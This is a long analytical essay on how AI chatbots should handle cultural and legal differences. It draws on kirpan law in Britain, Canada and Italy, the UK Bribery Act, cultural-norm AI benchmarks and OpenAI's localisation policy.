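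Britain's exemption for the kirpan may change. In June 2026, a court sentenced Vickrum Digwa, a 23-year-old British Sikh, to life imprisonment for stabbing 18-year-old Henry Nowak to death with an eight-inch blade. Daily Excelsior's *Not about Sikhism* (2026) reports that Digwa had attempted a religious defence for the weapon. Eastern Eye's *Mahmood pledges review of Sikh dagger laws after Nowak murder* (2026) reports that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, has since promised to examine the legal definition of the kirpan and has not ruled out changing the exemption. Nowak's family wants limits on the size, type and visibility of religious blades. The Sikh Federation, a British campaign group, has accused Mahmood's department of "inappropriately targeting" the kirpan to distract from police failures in the case (Manga, *Sikh Federation says Kirpan 'Targeted' to 'deflect' from Policing Failure*,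 2026).

The exemption covers only carrying a blade, never using it on someone. The family's proposals would narrow it without ending it.

### A kirpan in a Montreal school

In November 2001, a boy of about twelve named Gurbaj Singh Multani accidentally dropped his kirpan in a school yard in Quebec. The school board was willing to let him keep wearing it if he sealed it inside his clothes, and his parents agreed. The school's governing board refused because its code of conduct banned weapons. The school board's commissioners upheld the refusal and said he could instead wear a pendant or a kirpan made of a harmless material. He believed his religion required a metal kirpan, and he moved to a private school.

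He won at the Supreme Court of Canada in *Multani v. Commission scolaire Marguerite-Bourgeoys* (2006). The majority first asked whether the ban interfered with his freedom of religion. For this, he had to show only that he sincerely believed he had to wear a metal kirpan. It made no difference that other Sikhs accept a substitute, because some people follow their religion's rules more strictly than others.

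The school authorities then had to justify the ban. The judges accepted that school safety was important enough to limit a right, and that banning a blade served that aim. But a ban must also restrict the right no more than is reasonably necessary, and this one failed because a lower court had already set out a workable alternative. The boy would wear the kirpan under his clothes, in a wooden sheath sewn into a sturdy cloth envelope, which would be sewn to the shoulder strap. Staff could check it, he had to report its loss at once, and he would permanently lose the right to wear it if he broke the terms.

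Quebec's Court of Appeal had disagreed. It thought these conditions only delayed access to a dangerous object, and it saw no reason for schools to be less strict than courtrooms or aircraft. The Supreme Court answered that schools aim for reasonable safety, not absolute safety, which would require metal detectors and a ban on table knives in the cafeteria. Scissors and baseball bats were easier to get than a dagger sewn into a boy's clothing, and nobody had reported a violent incident involving a kirpan in a school. This reasoning is convincing for a sealed kirpan on a pupil whom the teachers know, but it is weaker support for an adult who wears one openly among strangers.

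### A knife in a belt in Goito

In March 2013, local police in Goito, a town in northern Italy, stopped an Indian Sikh with a knife in his belt. The knife was 18.5 centimetres long, including the handle. He refused to hand it over, saying that his religion required him to carry it, and a court in Mantua fined him 2,000 euros. Italian law punishes people who carry such an object outside their home without a "justified reason", so the case depended on whether religion counted as one.

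Italy's first rulings on the kirpan acquitted the Sikh defendants, according to ASAPS, an association of supporters of Italy's traffic police. In this case, VelvetNews (2017) reported that even the prosecutor's office at the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, asked the judges to annul the conviction. The judges nevertheless upheld it.

*Sentenza 15 maggio 2017, n. 24084* (Corte di Cassazione, 2017) explains that a justified reason for carrying a blade has to fit the object, the person, the place and the time. A gardener may carry a knife on the way to prune trees, and a surgeon may carry a scalpel on her rounds, but neither may do so off duty. The judges could have based the whole decision on this test, because a Sikh's reason for carrying a kirpan applies everywhere and always, and accepting it would exempt him from the rule altogether.

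The judges said that a multi-ethnic society needs "a common core in which immigrants and host society must recognise each other", as Law and Pluralism's *Italian Court of Cassation (Corte di Cassazione), Criminal Section First, No. 24084* translates it. In their view, immigrants need not abandon their culture of origin, but they must conform their values to those of the Western world, which they have freely chosen to join, and check in advance that what they do is lawful there. The judges concluded that no religious belief can justify carrying weapons, or objects capable of causing injury, in a public place.

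Italian scholars objected mostly to the passage on values. In *Sikh condannato per porto del kirpan*, Negri (2017) wrote that the duty to conform to Western values is vague and undefined, and noted that the court had decided two similar cases in 2016. Simoni (2017) thought it was a mistake to tie a case about a knife to a general duty on immigrants, whether or not the man should have lost.

The vagueness matters because Western countries disagree about the kirpan. Britain and Canada are Western too, and a Sikh born in Leicester who carries a kirpan in Milan is following a practice that British law permits. On a four-day visit, he is bound by Italy's ban on carrying knives, but he hasn't chosen to settle there, so the argument from free choice doesn't apply to him. That argument is also open to the doubts that Kukathas raised about refugees and children.

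The judges also quoted Italy's Constitutional Court on the need for "strict proportionality" when a state limits worship, but never asked whether a lesser restriction, such as a sealed sheath, would have been enough. They also used some Sikhs' choices to judge what the religion requires of others. They cited a 2013 European judgment about employees who wanted to wear crosses, noted that Sikhs in the same workplace had agreed to leave off their turbans or kirpans, and inferred that the religious duty is not absolute, which the Canadian judges had refused to do. The European judgment was less one-sided than the Italian court suggested. It went against a nurse whose hospital had told her to remove her cross, but in favour of Nadia Eweida, an airline worker who wanted to wear hers.

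Italian law has since become harsher. A decree of February 2026, which became law in April, created a new offence of carrying a blade longer than eight centimetres outside the home without a justified reason. Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo del decreto-legge 24 febbraio 2026, n. 23* (2026) sets the penalty at six months to three years in prison and allows the authorities to suspend the offender's driving licence for up to a year. The article on knives contains no religious exemption. In one of the cases that the Court of Cassation decided in 2016, a man paid a fine for carrying a kirpan with an 8.7-centimetre blade, which would now fall under the new offence.

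A shorter kirpan isn't safe either, because the older offence still covers it. Farruggio (2026), in *Il porto di strumenti da taglio*, notes that the older offence oddly has the higher minimum sentence, at one year. Farruggio also explains that the main question for most knives is still whether the carrier has a justified reason, but that the law accepts no reason for some types, including pointed, double-edged blades. A defendant could still ask a court to depart from the 2017 ruling, but a tourist should not count on the court agreeing.

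European human rights law has not settled the difference between these countries. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects religious practice but allows limits necessary for public order or the rights of others, so it probably permits both the British exemption and the Italian ban.

### The cultural defence

An exemption such as the British one makes carrying the kirpan lawful. Defendants without an exemption sometimes raise a cultural defence, asking the court to excuse them or punish them less because their culture shaped what they did. Few legal systems recognise this as a separate defence, so lawyers usually present the cultural evidence under an existing one, such as provocation. Diritto.it's *Scriminanti culturali* (2017) interprets the Goito judgment as a refusal to let culture justify a crime.

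The American political scientist Alison Dundes Renteln makes the fullest case for such a defence in *The Cultural Defense* (2004). She argues that culture shapes how people understand a situation, so a court that shuts out evidence about it judges a newcomer by someone else's idea of what is reasonable. To guard against false claims, she would have the court ask three questions:

1. Is the person a member of the group?
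2. Does the group have the practice?
3. Did the practice influence the person when they acted?

She would also refuse the defence where the practice causes others irreparable harm. The questions are sensible for a court because a defendant facing prison has a strong motive to invent a custom. A man who says he carries an eight-inch blade for religious reasons should have to show that this is true.

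But on each question the defendant has to prove that he belongs, which is easiest if he fits a stereotype. To decide whether someone is a Sikh, a court will look at his name, hair, clothes and friends, much as a chatbot looks for cues. This may count against an English convert called Claire, or an initiated man who has since cut his hair. To establish the practice, the court hears an expert on what Sikhs do, who may not mention that some accept a pendant in place of a full-sized kirpan. Nobody can observe a motive, so on the third question the court is likely to infer the defendant's motive from what is typical of the group. These tests are hardest to pass for someone who has lived between two cultures for thirty years and has kept some customs and dropped others, even if he is entirely sincere.

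The Canadian approach avoids part of this problem by dropping the second question. A claimant doesn't need to show that his religion officially requires the practice. Judges still assess his sincerity partly by whether the belief fits his other religious practices, so the man with short hair might have to explain why he carries a kirpan but cuts his hair.

A chatbot that explains the law doesn't need any of the three answers. Courts ask for proof because people might lie to get an acquittal. Nobody gains anything by falsely telling a chatbot that he carries a kirpan, and a user who is only curious about the Italian rule can get the same answer as one who wears the dagger every day.

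### Okin's objection

Deferring to custom can also favour the wrong people. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argues that many customs which groups ask others to respect give men control over women, above all in marriage and the home. The people who speak for a group are usually its older men, so a state that defers to "the culture" tends to strengthen them. Her examples include cultural defences in court. In one New York case, Dong Lu Chen killed his wife with a hammer after she told him of an affair. An anthropologist testified about how Chinese men respond to adultery. This was a man's version of Chinese culture, which Chen's wife could no longer dispute, and in 1989 the judge gave Chen probation.

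The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri replied in the same book that Okin looked at minority cultures from outside and took the dominant Western one as her standard. Women in those minorities often defend their traditions, or work to change them from within, and don't need outsiders to tell them they are oppressed. Her reply is a fair answer to anyone who would dismiss a whole culture, but it doesn't help a woman who has no say in what her community's tradition is.

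Okin's objection is much weaker against the kirpan, because initiated women carry it as well as men and wearing it gives nobody authority over another Sikh. The objection could still apply if the wearer had no choice. In the Montreal case, the father brought the claim on behalf of his minor son, so someone might ask whose belief was at stake. The court had a sworn statement from the boy, which is some protection, though a child of that age may find it hard to disagree with his parents. A chatbot could take a similar precaution. If a father asks how to make his reluctant daughter wear a kirpan on a school trip, it should give him the rules and also take her reluctance seriously, because she would be the one wearing it.

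### What to pack for Milan

Suppose Harjit Singh, who lives in Leicester, asks a chatbot what to pack for four days in Milan. He wears a kirpan but doesn't mention it, because he hardly thinks about it at home. The chatbot has stored his name.

| Response | What the chatbot tells him | Result for Harjit | Result for a user with the same name and no kirpan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer his religion from his name | Leave your kirpan at home | He gets the warning | He learns that the chatbot has guessed his religion, perhaps wrongly |
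| Infer his norms from where he lives | Religious reasons make a kirpan lawful | He may be arrested | He reads something irrelevant |
| Ask | Do you carry anything for religious reasons? | He gets the warning if he answers | He answers a question he may find odd |
| Ignore | Take a light jacket and a plug adaptor | He gets no warning | He gets a good list |
| Conditional answer | The same list, with a line on knives, including religious ones | He gets the warning and discloses nothing | He reads one extra line |

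Inferring from Harjit's name gives him the right answer, but many people called Singh are Hindus, and most Sikhs with that name don't wear a kirpan. The second guess is worse because it correctly treats him as a British Sikh whom British law protects, yet advice based on those facts could put him in prison.

The question works better if the chatbot asks it of every traveller, as doctors can with patients, and if it covers anything they always carry, such as tablets, tools or a religious object.

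A chatbot that ignores his background when writing his packing list fails him without anyone noticing. He can't be expected to ask about the law, because he has no reason to think of his kirpan as a legal problem. The chatbot should mention the danger unprompted, because carrying the kirpan can get him detained, whereas a visitor's mistake with a gift or a greeting usually causes only some embarrassment.

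It can't mention every danger, or the list would be unreadable. One can estimate whether a warning is worth its space:

*value of a warning = share of users it applies to × chance that they don't know × average harm if nobody tells them*

These numbers are invented and use the earlier scale, on which the effort of answering a simple question counts as one point. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 would take a banned blade to Italy, half of them don't know the law, and the average harm is 2,000 points. The warning is then worth 0.001 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 1 point per user, while the effort of reading one more line is perhaps 0.1 points. The chatbot should therefore include it for everybody, including anglers and cooks. A warning about a danger that affected one traveller in 100,000 would be worth only 0.01 points, and the chatbot could leave it out. But if Harjit writes that he is an initiated Sikh,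 the probability that he would take a banned blade rises from one in 1,000 to nearly one, and omitting the warning would be a serious failure.

The AI can give a short warning, such as "You should check Italian law before carrying a knife there. A blade over 8 cm can mean six months to three years in prison, shorter ones can also be illegal, and Italy's highest criminal court has ruled that religious belief doesn't justify carrying a knife, including a kirpan." The warning would be the same for a Sikh from Toronto or Amritsar, although India's constitution expressly protects the wearing of kirpans. If Harjit were flying to Belfast instead, the advice would change completely. The legal answer depends on his destination, which he has already typed.

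The chatbot needs current law. If it used only the 2017 judgment, it might tell him that he risked a fine, and if it relied on today's British exemption after Parliament had changed it, it could mislead a visitor to London.

If Harjit replies that he does wear a kirpan, what he does will depend partly on his own convictions, and he may decide not to go. A pendant would hardly count as an object capable of causing injury, and some Sikhs would accept it for a few days, though Gurbaj Singh Multani would not. The chatbot can mention the option without assuring Harjit that it satisfies his religion, and suggest that he ask his gurdwara, the Sikh place of worship, or Sikhs in Italy what they do. It shouldn't promise that a kirpan in a suitcase is safe, because the offence is carrying the blade outside one's home, and an Italian lawyer or consulate can better explain what that covers.

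A chatbot can tell Harjit that Italian courts treat carrying a kirpan as a crime without lending support to the rule or to the judges' remarks about Western values. Harjit can accept that this is how the courts rule while thinking the law unjust. Telling him to respect Italian values would be a moral judgment that he didn't ask for. If he wants to know whether the ruling was fair, the chatbot can give him the court's reasons and the scholars' objections. If he asks how to hide the kirpan from the police, it should decline, but it can still help him write to an Italian member of parliament about an exemption.

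The Goito judges expected people to find out in advance what the law requires, if necessary with the help of "enlightened advisers", a phrase they took from European case law. A man who asks a chatbot about his trip before he leaves is making a reasonable attempt to do that.

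## A gift across a border: two parties, two customs

Harjit's packing list mainly affects Harjit, but a letter also affects the person who receives it. Suppose Lin Yue, who grew up in Chengdu, works in London for a British company that makes water meters. In September, she asks a chatbot to write a letter to Mr Zhao, an official at Shanghai's water authority. The letter should wish him a happy Mid-Autumn Festival and offer him a box of mooncakes, pastries that people in China give to relatives, friends and business contacts for the festival. Zhao's department will soon choose a supplier of water meters.

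Only Lin is the chatbot's user. Zhao will read what it writes, but he can't tell it how he likes people to address him or that a gift would embarrass him.

### The law on the mooncakes

Under section 6 of the UK's *Bribery Act 2010*, Lin commits an offence if all of these are true:

1. She offers, promises or gives Zhao a financial or other advantage.
2. She intends it to influence him in his official role.
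3. She intends to win or keep business, or to gain an advantage in business.
4. The written law that applies to Zhao neither permits nor requires him to be influenced by it.

An offer is enough, so the email itself could be the crime, even if Zhao never answers it. The maximum sentence is ten years. The Act covers Lin because she is writing from London, even though Zhao is in Shanghai. It would still cover her if she made the offer over dinner in Shanghai, because she ordinarily lives in the UK, whatever passport she holds.

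Written law means a constitution, legislation or published court decisions, so a custom doesn't count, however old it is. A Chinese rule that let officials accept small gifts might still fail the fourth condition, because it would not necessarily permit officials to be influenced by them.

If Zhao were a buyer at a private firm, only the general offence in section 1 could apply. It covers payments meant to make someone act improperly, which means in breach of an expectation of good faith, impartiality or trust. Under section 5, the test is what "a reasonable person in the United Kingdom" would expect, so Lin's upbringing doesn't change it. Where UK law doesn't govern the work, the court must disregard local custom unless the local written law permits or requires it.

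The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act may also apply, for instance if her company's shares trade on an American exchange. It bans giving officials anything of value to win or keep business by getting them to misuse their position. The US Department of Justice's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, written with the financial regulator, explains that a defendant can escape conviction by proving that the payment was lawful under the written law of the official's country. The Ministry of Justice's 2011 guidance, *The Bribery Act 2010*, says that in Britain the prosecution must instead show that the written law did not permit the official to be influenced.

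The American defence rarely succeeds. It isn't enough that the foreign country has no law against the payment or never prosecutes anyone for it. In *United States v. Kozeny*, a defendant relied on a rule in Azerbaijan that spared people from punishment if they reported the bribes they had paid. The court held that the rule didn't make the bribes lawful.

### Why written law counts and custom doesn't

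The British rule follows the anti-bribery convention of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The Law Commission's *Reforming Bribery* (2008), the report that led to the Act, quotes the convention's official commentary. Under that commentary, a bribe is an offence whatever its value and whatever people believe about local custom, unless the official's own written law allows it. The exception exists partly to respect each state's right to decide what its officials may accept.

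The rule therefore leaves more to China than it first appears to, because it allows for China's published rules and excludes only local custom. A company can check a published rule before it acts, whereas a court would have to rely on witnesses to establish a custom. The witnesses who know most about gifts to officials may be people who profit from them.

Lin may also remember a custom that has since changed. In 2013, the Communist Party's discipline commission banned officials from buying mooncakes with public money as part of a campaign against extravagance. Zhao might worry about receiving a box of mooncakes, even though Zhao's predecessor would have been pleased to get one.

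Critics reply that the rule treats ordinary courtesy as corruption. During the consultation, a council of English judges told the Law Commission that British and European standards "are not universally recognised as the standards to be applied elsewhere". The judges were discussing facilitation payments, small sums that get an official to do a routine job. These are harder to defend than festival gifts, but the judges' argument applies to both. A festival gift is supposed to maintain a relationship, and someone who stops sending one may seem to be ending it.

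The government's guidance also gives the critics some support. In its foreword, the justice secretary assures companies that they can still take clients to Wimbledon or the Grand Prix. A reasonable person in the UK finds that normal, so British business customs influence the standard, while Chinese customs count only if they appear in a statute.

Still, the offence in section 6 requires an intention to influence the official and to gain business by it, so a gift that is only a courtesy isn't an offence under it. But goodwill from a man who is about to award a contract is worth money, and Lin herself may not be able to say where courtesy ends. The law sets no minimum value that would help her; Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026*, a guide for lawyers, notes this about the general offences. Almost eight years after the Act took effect, Hardingham's *The corporate hospitality Guidelines under the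 UK Bribery Act* found no case law on hospitality.

The Law Commission had also proposed a defence for people who reasonably believed that the official's law allowed the gift, but the Act doesn't include it. If a chatbot wrongly tells Lin that Chinese law lets Zhao be influenced by her present, believing it won't give her a defence.

### What remains allowed

Official guidance in both countries allows ordinary hospitality. The Ministry of Justice thinks a routine courtesy, such as a ride from the airport or a meal and tickets to an event, is unlikely by itself to suggest a bribe. A five-star holiday unrelated to the company's work is much more likely to suggest one. Even a modest gift, though, can be treated as a bribe if there is direct evidence of a corrupt purpose.

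The US Department of Justice gives an example close to Lin's. A company's executives give a moderately priced crystal vase as a wedding present to the general manager of a state-owned electricity supplier with which the company has a contract. The gift is lawful if they give it openly, record it in the company's books and comply with local law, and if it is customary there and reasonable for the occasion. Custom can help show that a present wasn't a bribe, though it can't make a bribe legal. At the other extreme, a New Jersey telecommunications company paid for about 315 trips by Chinese officials. The trips, some of them labelled "factory inspections", included visits to Disney World and Las Vegas.

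The American guide dates from 2020. President Trump paused new investigations in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed them that June with narrower priorities, but this has no effect on British law. Applied to Lin's letter, the guidance suggests roughly the following:

| What Lin offers Zhao | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Good wishes and nothing else | No advantage, so no bribe |
| A desk calendar with the company's logo | Very unlikely to lead to a prosecution |
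| Mooncakes sent openly to his office, with no contract pending | Probably acceptable if Chinese rules and her company's policy allow them |
| The same mooncakes while he compares bids | Risky, because the timing suggests an attempt to influence him |
| A beach holiday for his family | Almost certainly a bribe |

A chatbot that writes the email without comment could make Lin's position worse. If it adds a friendly line such as "We hope we can count on your support this autumn", it creates evidence of a motive she may not have had. It could instead write the greeting, leave out the gift and explain why: "I haven't mentioned the mooncakes. Offering a gift to a foreign official who is about to award a contract can be a crime in the UK, even where such gifts are customary. I'd check with your legal department first." A colleague from Leeds should get the same warning, so the chatbot doesn't need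 to know where Lin grew up. It shouldn't suggest that she is corrupt, since she may have thought of the mooncakes the way her colleagues think of a Christmas card. If she replies that the gift is meant to win the contract, the chatbot should refuse to write the offer or to disguise its purpose.

### Whose manners should the letter follow?

Apart from the gift, the law hardly affects the letter. It doesn't govern whether Lin uses Zhao's title or mentions the contract in her first sentence. But the chatbot still has to choose, and it can't always find a neutral option. Chinese has an everyday and a polite word for "you", so anyone who translates an English letter into Chinese has to pick one or avoid both.

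Zhao's expectations are the better guide for greetings and forms of address, because politeness fails if the reader doesn't recognise it. His nationality is weak evidence of those expectations, since he may have studied in Manchester and find elaborate courtesy tiresome. His last email is better evidence, and the chatbot can match how he signed it and addressed Lin. She may know more about writing to Chinese officials than the chatbot does, or she may have left at 17 and never written to one, so the chatbot should offer a draft she can easily change.

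Lin should decide what to ask for in the letter and how firmly. A chatbot that adds an apology on the assumption that Chinese readers expect one makes her apologise for something she may not regret.

Translation needs more care than drafting, because the user often can't read the result. Suppose Lin's manager Tom, who knows no Chinese, wants to tell Zhao's office, "You have missed the deadline again. We need the forms by Friday." A literal translation may sound like a rebuke. But if the chatbot changes it to "We would be grateful for the forms when convenient" without telling Tom, he will expect the forms by Friday and Zhao's office won't know they are due then.

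It seems right for the chatbot to adjust titles and polite pronouns without telling Tom, since good human interpreters smooth over such small things all the time and noting every change would be tedious. But when a change would affect how the reader understands a demand, a promise or a refusal, the chatbot should translate what Tom wrote, tell him how it may sound and offer a gentler version that keeps the Friday deadline. If Zhao's office replies that it will "study the matter", the chatbot should give Tom those words and add that they can be a polite no. It shouldn't translate them as "no", because that would present a guess about what Zhao means as something he said.

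### Tying a norm to the situation

Some AI research ties norms to a situation, such as a dinner or a business letter, rather than to the user's identity. An early test, *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), asked models whether someone's behaviour in a short story was socially acceptable. The models were given either no context, the country, the country and a general value, or the specific rule of conduct. On F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy into a score from 0 to 1, Llama 2 13B (2023) scored 0.48 without context, 0.47 with the country and 0.65 with the rule. Three other models also did much better with the rule than with the country alone, though GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama hardly changed. These models are very old, but the pattern resembles the newer finding about thermometers, where models knew the user's country and still chose the wrong unit.

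If a specific rule helps more than a country's name, a system could work out the rule first and then write the answer. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) split these steps between two models. They started with 610 norms, many taken from *NormAd*, covering 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these into stories in which a person follows the norm, breaks it or has yet to act. A model called the norm generator learned to state the norm behind a story. It then passes up to three norms to a second model, which writes the answer and needs no extra training.

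The generator's instructions forbid it to infer anyone's ethnicity, religion or cultural expectations from a name or a language, and they include the line "A location tells you the setting, not every participant's beliefs." For one group of test questions that don't name a country, the instructions require two or three norms from different places, each presented as a possibility, which is very close to a conditional answer. The study doesn't measure whether the generator obeys the ban on guessing.

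Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 483 questions about customs, each with a reference norm that a good answer should reflect. Coverage is the share of answers that contain at least one claim matching the reference. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference, averaged across answers. An answer that makes four such claims, one of which matches, scores 25 per cent.

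| What the answering model received | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Norms from an untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Norms from the trained generator | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Most of the gain in coverage came from having a model state the norms first, and training the generator added only about four points. The gain is probably exaggerated, because for 407 of the questions the generator's instructions revealed that the behaviour broke a norm, and the answering model did not get that hint when it worked alone. Two people also rated answers to 50 of the questions. In their ratings, coverage was 73 per cent with the trained generator and 51 per cent without one, but an untrained generator that had seen three examples did about as well as the trained one, at 75 per cent.

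The method improved both scores for all 14 answering models. The gains were generally greater for smaller models, and the largest tested had 27 billion parameters, so a leading chatbot might gain much less.

Lin's letter would expose two gaps in the design. The design has no mechanism for resolving conflicts between norms, and her letter involves the norms of two places. The generator is also instructed to supply customs, not legal advice, so it might correctly report that people in China give mooncakes at the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the second model could then write an offer that breaks British law. Such a system needs a separate legal check before it uses a custom.

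One of the study's examples describes a custom that could mislead a chatbot: a guest in Iran should decline a second helping before accepting it, so a single refusal isn't final. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody independently validated such statements as generalisations about a country. Refusing a gift once or twice out of politeness is also familiar to many people in China. If Lin has already offered the mooncakes and Zhao replies that she is too kind and mustn't trouble herself, a chatbot that applied this custom would tell her to offer again. But Zhao may be refusing because his job requires it, and a second offer would add to the evidence against her. When the gift is for an official, the chatbot should advise her to accept the first refusal and thank him for his reply.

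## National versions of a chatbot, and residents who come from elsewhere

Lin's chatbot had to combine British law and Chinese manners in a single letter. A company can also make such choices in advance for a whole country through localisation, which means adapting one AI system to that country's language, law and customs. Someone who has always lived there may hardly notice, but for residents who come from elsewhere, the company has already chosen which country's language, law and customs the chatbot assumes by default.

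OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the company's rules for national versions of ChatGPT. Only a few countries can build a leading AI model themselves, and governments have told OpenAI that they want more than a translated ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore plans to keep one global model and adapt it country by country.

### What a country may change

| Part of ChatGPT's answer | Can a national version change it? |
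|---|---|
| Language and tone | Yes |
| Content that local law forbids | It can leave this out, but each reply must state what kind of information is missing and why |
| Extra information | It can add this if the reply identifies it |
| Substance and balance of the facts | No |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | No |
| Refusal to help with persecution, mass surveillance and other severe harms | No |

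OpenAI says localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented", which is hard to reconcile with the rule on omissions. If a country's law requires the chatbot to leave out two of the five main arguments in a debate, the reply is no longer balanced. A notice about the omission doesn't restore the balance, though it does let the user know that she should look elsewhere.

OpenAI is franker about this in the Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave. The October 2025 version states that localisation should never override the binding rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance" (OpenAI, 2025). Where a local law conflicts with balance, the law can therefore take precedence.

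Estonia is a fairly easy case. In February 2026, OpenAI was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students there, adapted to local curricula and teaching methods, though OpenAI gave no results. Roughly a quarter of Estonia's residents speak Russian as their first language. Suppose a Russian-speaking pupil in Narva asks how Estonia became part of the Soviet Union in 1940. The chatbot can explain it in simple Estonian or in Russian, and follow the order of her textbook. If it keeps to OpenAI's rule, it gives her the same facts about the occupation as a pupil in Tartu or a tourist from Moscow, and it doesn't need to guess what her grandparents told her. But a curriculum also determines which events a class spends time on, so following it changes the emphasis even if every fact stays the same.

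OpenAI's ban on helping with severe harms applies to every use of its models, but its rules on facts, disclosure and safety information cover only products that it offers directly to consumers. The Model Spec encourages but does not require administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow these rules. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to educational institutions, so the rules may not bind an Estonian school.

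### What the model should assume about a user

In any national version, the model has to decide what to assume about the user. The Model Spec allows it to infer the user's circumstances, ask about them or ignore them. The model may depart from its weakest rules, which OpenAI calls guidelines, because of "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". If a request is unclear, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. But it should avoid trivial questions and generally assume that users have goals and preferences "similar to an average, reasonable human being".

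That last phrase is awkward for people who live between cultures. The Bribery Act also relies on a reasonable person, but it specifies one in the United Kingdom. An average over all of humanity describes nobody, and it doesn't resolve the question the woman in Oslo has about her brother. The Model Spec also requires the model to assume a weak preference for "self-actualization", among other things. An eldest daughter deciding whether to leave her parents may not share that preference.

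The instruction to state assumptions is more useful. The chatbot can say "I'm assuming you want to know what Norwegian law requires" in one line, and the user can correct the assumption without explaining where she comes from.

When the model acts for a user and can't find out what she prefers, the Model Spec asks it to make assumptions that would be acceptable in all plausible scenarios. A nurse who has an AI agent order lunch for a mixed hospital ward might get halal food without beef, which most of her colleagues could eat. The same approach fails for the brother in Lahore, because it would again favour the most demanding relatives.

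OpenAI commits to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI", but that commitment is too general to settle whether ChatGPT may save a guess about someone's faith.

None of these rules covers a user whose cues point to two communities at once. The localisation policy is about countries and never mentions residents who come from elsewhere. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since October 2025, but the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers and handling false premises, not localisation. Models also don't always follow the rules. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Model Spec, GPT-5.4 Thinking, a March 2026 model, scored 87 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the older GPT-4o.

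In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses to shape its model's values, Askell and Carlsmith explain that the company generally prefers cultivating good judgment to relying on rules. They don't define good values as "a fixed set of 'correct' values", and they want Claude to treat users as adults "capable of deciding what is good for them". They also want Claude to act ethically in ways that people from many traditions would find sensible and culturally aware.

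That last standard could mean that people from every tradition must approve of what Claude recommends, in which case the strictest community again determines the advice. It could also mean only that they must find their own view fairly described in the reply, and a conditional answer meets that standard well. The second reading is more workable and fits better with leaving the decision to the user.

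Judgment probably suits someone with two communities better than a fixed default, because no list of rules will anticipate her mixture. But Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that relying on judgment makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. The woman in Oslo can't know in advance which of her communities Claude will favour. Their document covers only general-use Claude models, so a specialised model for a government might follow different principles.

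### The reported version for the United Arab Emirates

Foreigners make up between about three-quarters and nearly nine-tenths of the population of the United Arab Emirates, depending on the year and source of the estimate. A version of ChatGPT made for the UAE would therefore have to serve a country where citizens are a small minority.

On the day OpenAI published its localisation policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with the AI company G42 to adapt ChatGPT to the UAE's language, political outlook and limits on speech. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

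OpenAI officials said this version was for the government's own use. Albergotti reported that the public would keep the global ChatGPT, which would withhold only content that Emirati law prohibits and would tell users when it did so. For the government, OpenAI would further train its existing model, for example in the local Arabic dialect, rather than build a new one.

Nine months later, on 2 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was in Abu Dhabi to sign four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), an account from the state news agency, doesn't mention a UAE version of ChatGPT. Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) reports that one of them, a five-year agreement, will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. Neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to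 have launched the special version or denied the February report. Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying the government partnership began early in 2026. That fits the timing of the talks but doesn't establish that both concerned the same project.

The government agreement is a more modest kind of localisation. It converts a set of regulations into a form AI systems can read, so the systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Officials can trace each check to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that the only pilot so far is for food imports. A mango importer must meet the same rules whether he is Emirati or Indian, so the system does not need to consider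 his culture.

### A nurse and an engineer in Abu Dhabi

A UAE version for the general public would be harder to get right. Nobody has announced one, but other governments may ask for something similar. Suppose Liza, a nurse from the Philippines, and Arjun, a Hindu engineer from India, both used such a version in Abu Dhabi.

| Question | What the answer should rely on |
|---|---|
| Liza: Can my employer keep my passport? | Emirati law |
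| Liza: How should I address a patient's father? | What the father expects, and he may be Emirati, Egyptian or Pakistani |
| Liza: How much should I send my parents? | Her own convictions and her family's expectations |
| Arjun: Which country's law will govern my divorce? | Emirati law, which may let him ask for Indian law |
| Arjun: Who is ahead in the Indian election? | The facts, which are the same everywhere |

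Only two of the five questions depend on anything specifically Emirati, and both depend on the law. Even the law isn't the same for all residents. A 2022 federal law gives non-Muslims their own civil rules on marriage and divorce, and lets foreigners invoke the law of their home country instead. A chatbot that took "local norms" to mean the family customs of Emirati Muslims would misinform Arjun about UAE law.

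A chatbot fluent in Emirati Arabic would be of little use to Liza, who speaks English at work and Tagalog at home, though it might help her translate for an Emirati patient.

A political line would not help with any of these questions. It could be harmful if Liza asked whether the country treats migrant workers fairly, because the government is a party to that dispute. OpenAI's rule on the balance of facts would forbid a consumer version from taking the government's side.

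Liza wouldn't be the user of the government version that OpenAI's officials described. If an official used it to summarise her complaint about an employer, she would, like Mr Zhao, be affected by a text she had no part in writing. Any notice about missing information would appear on the official's screen, and OpenAI's disclosure rule might not apply, since this would not be a consumer product.

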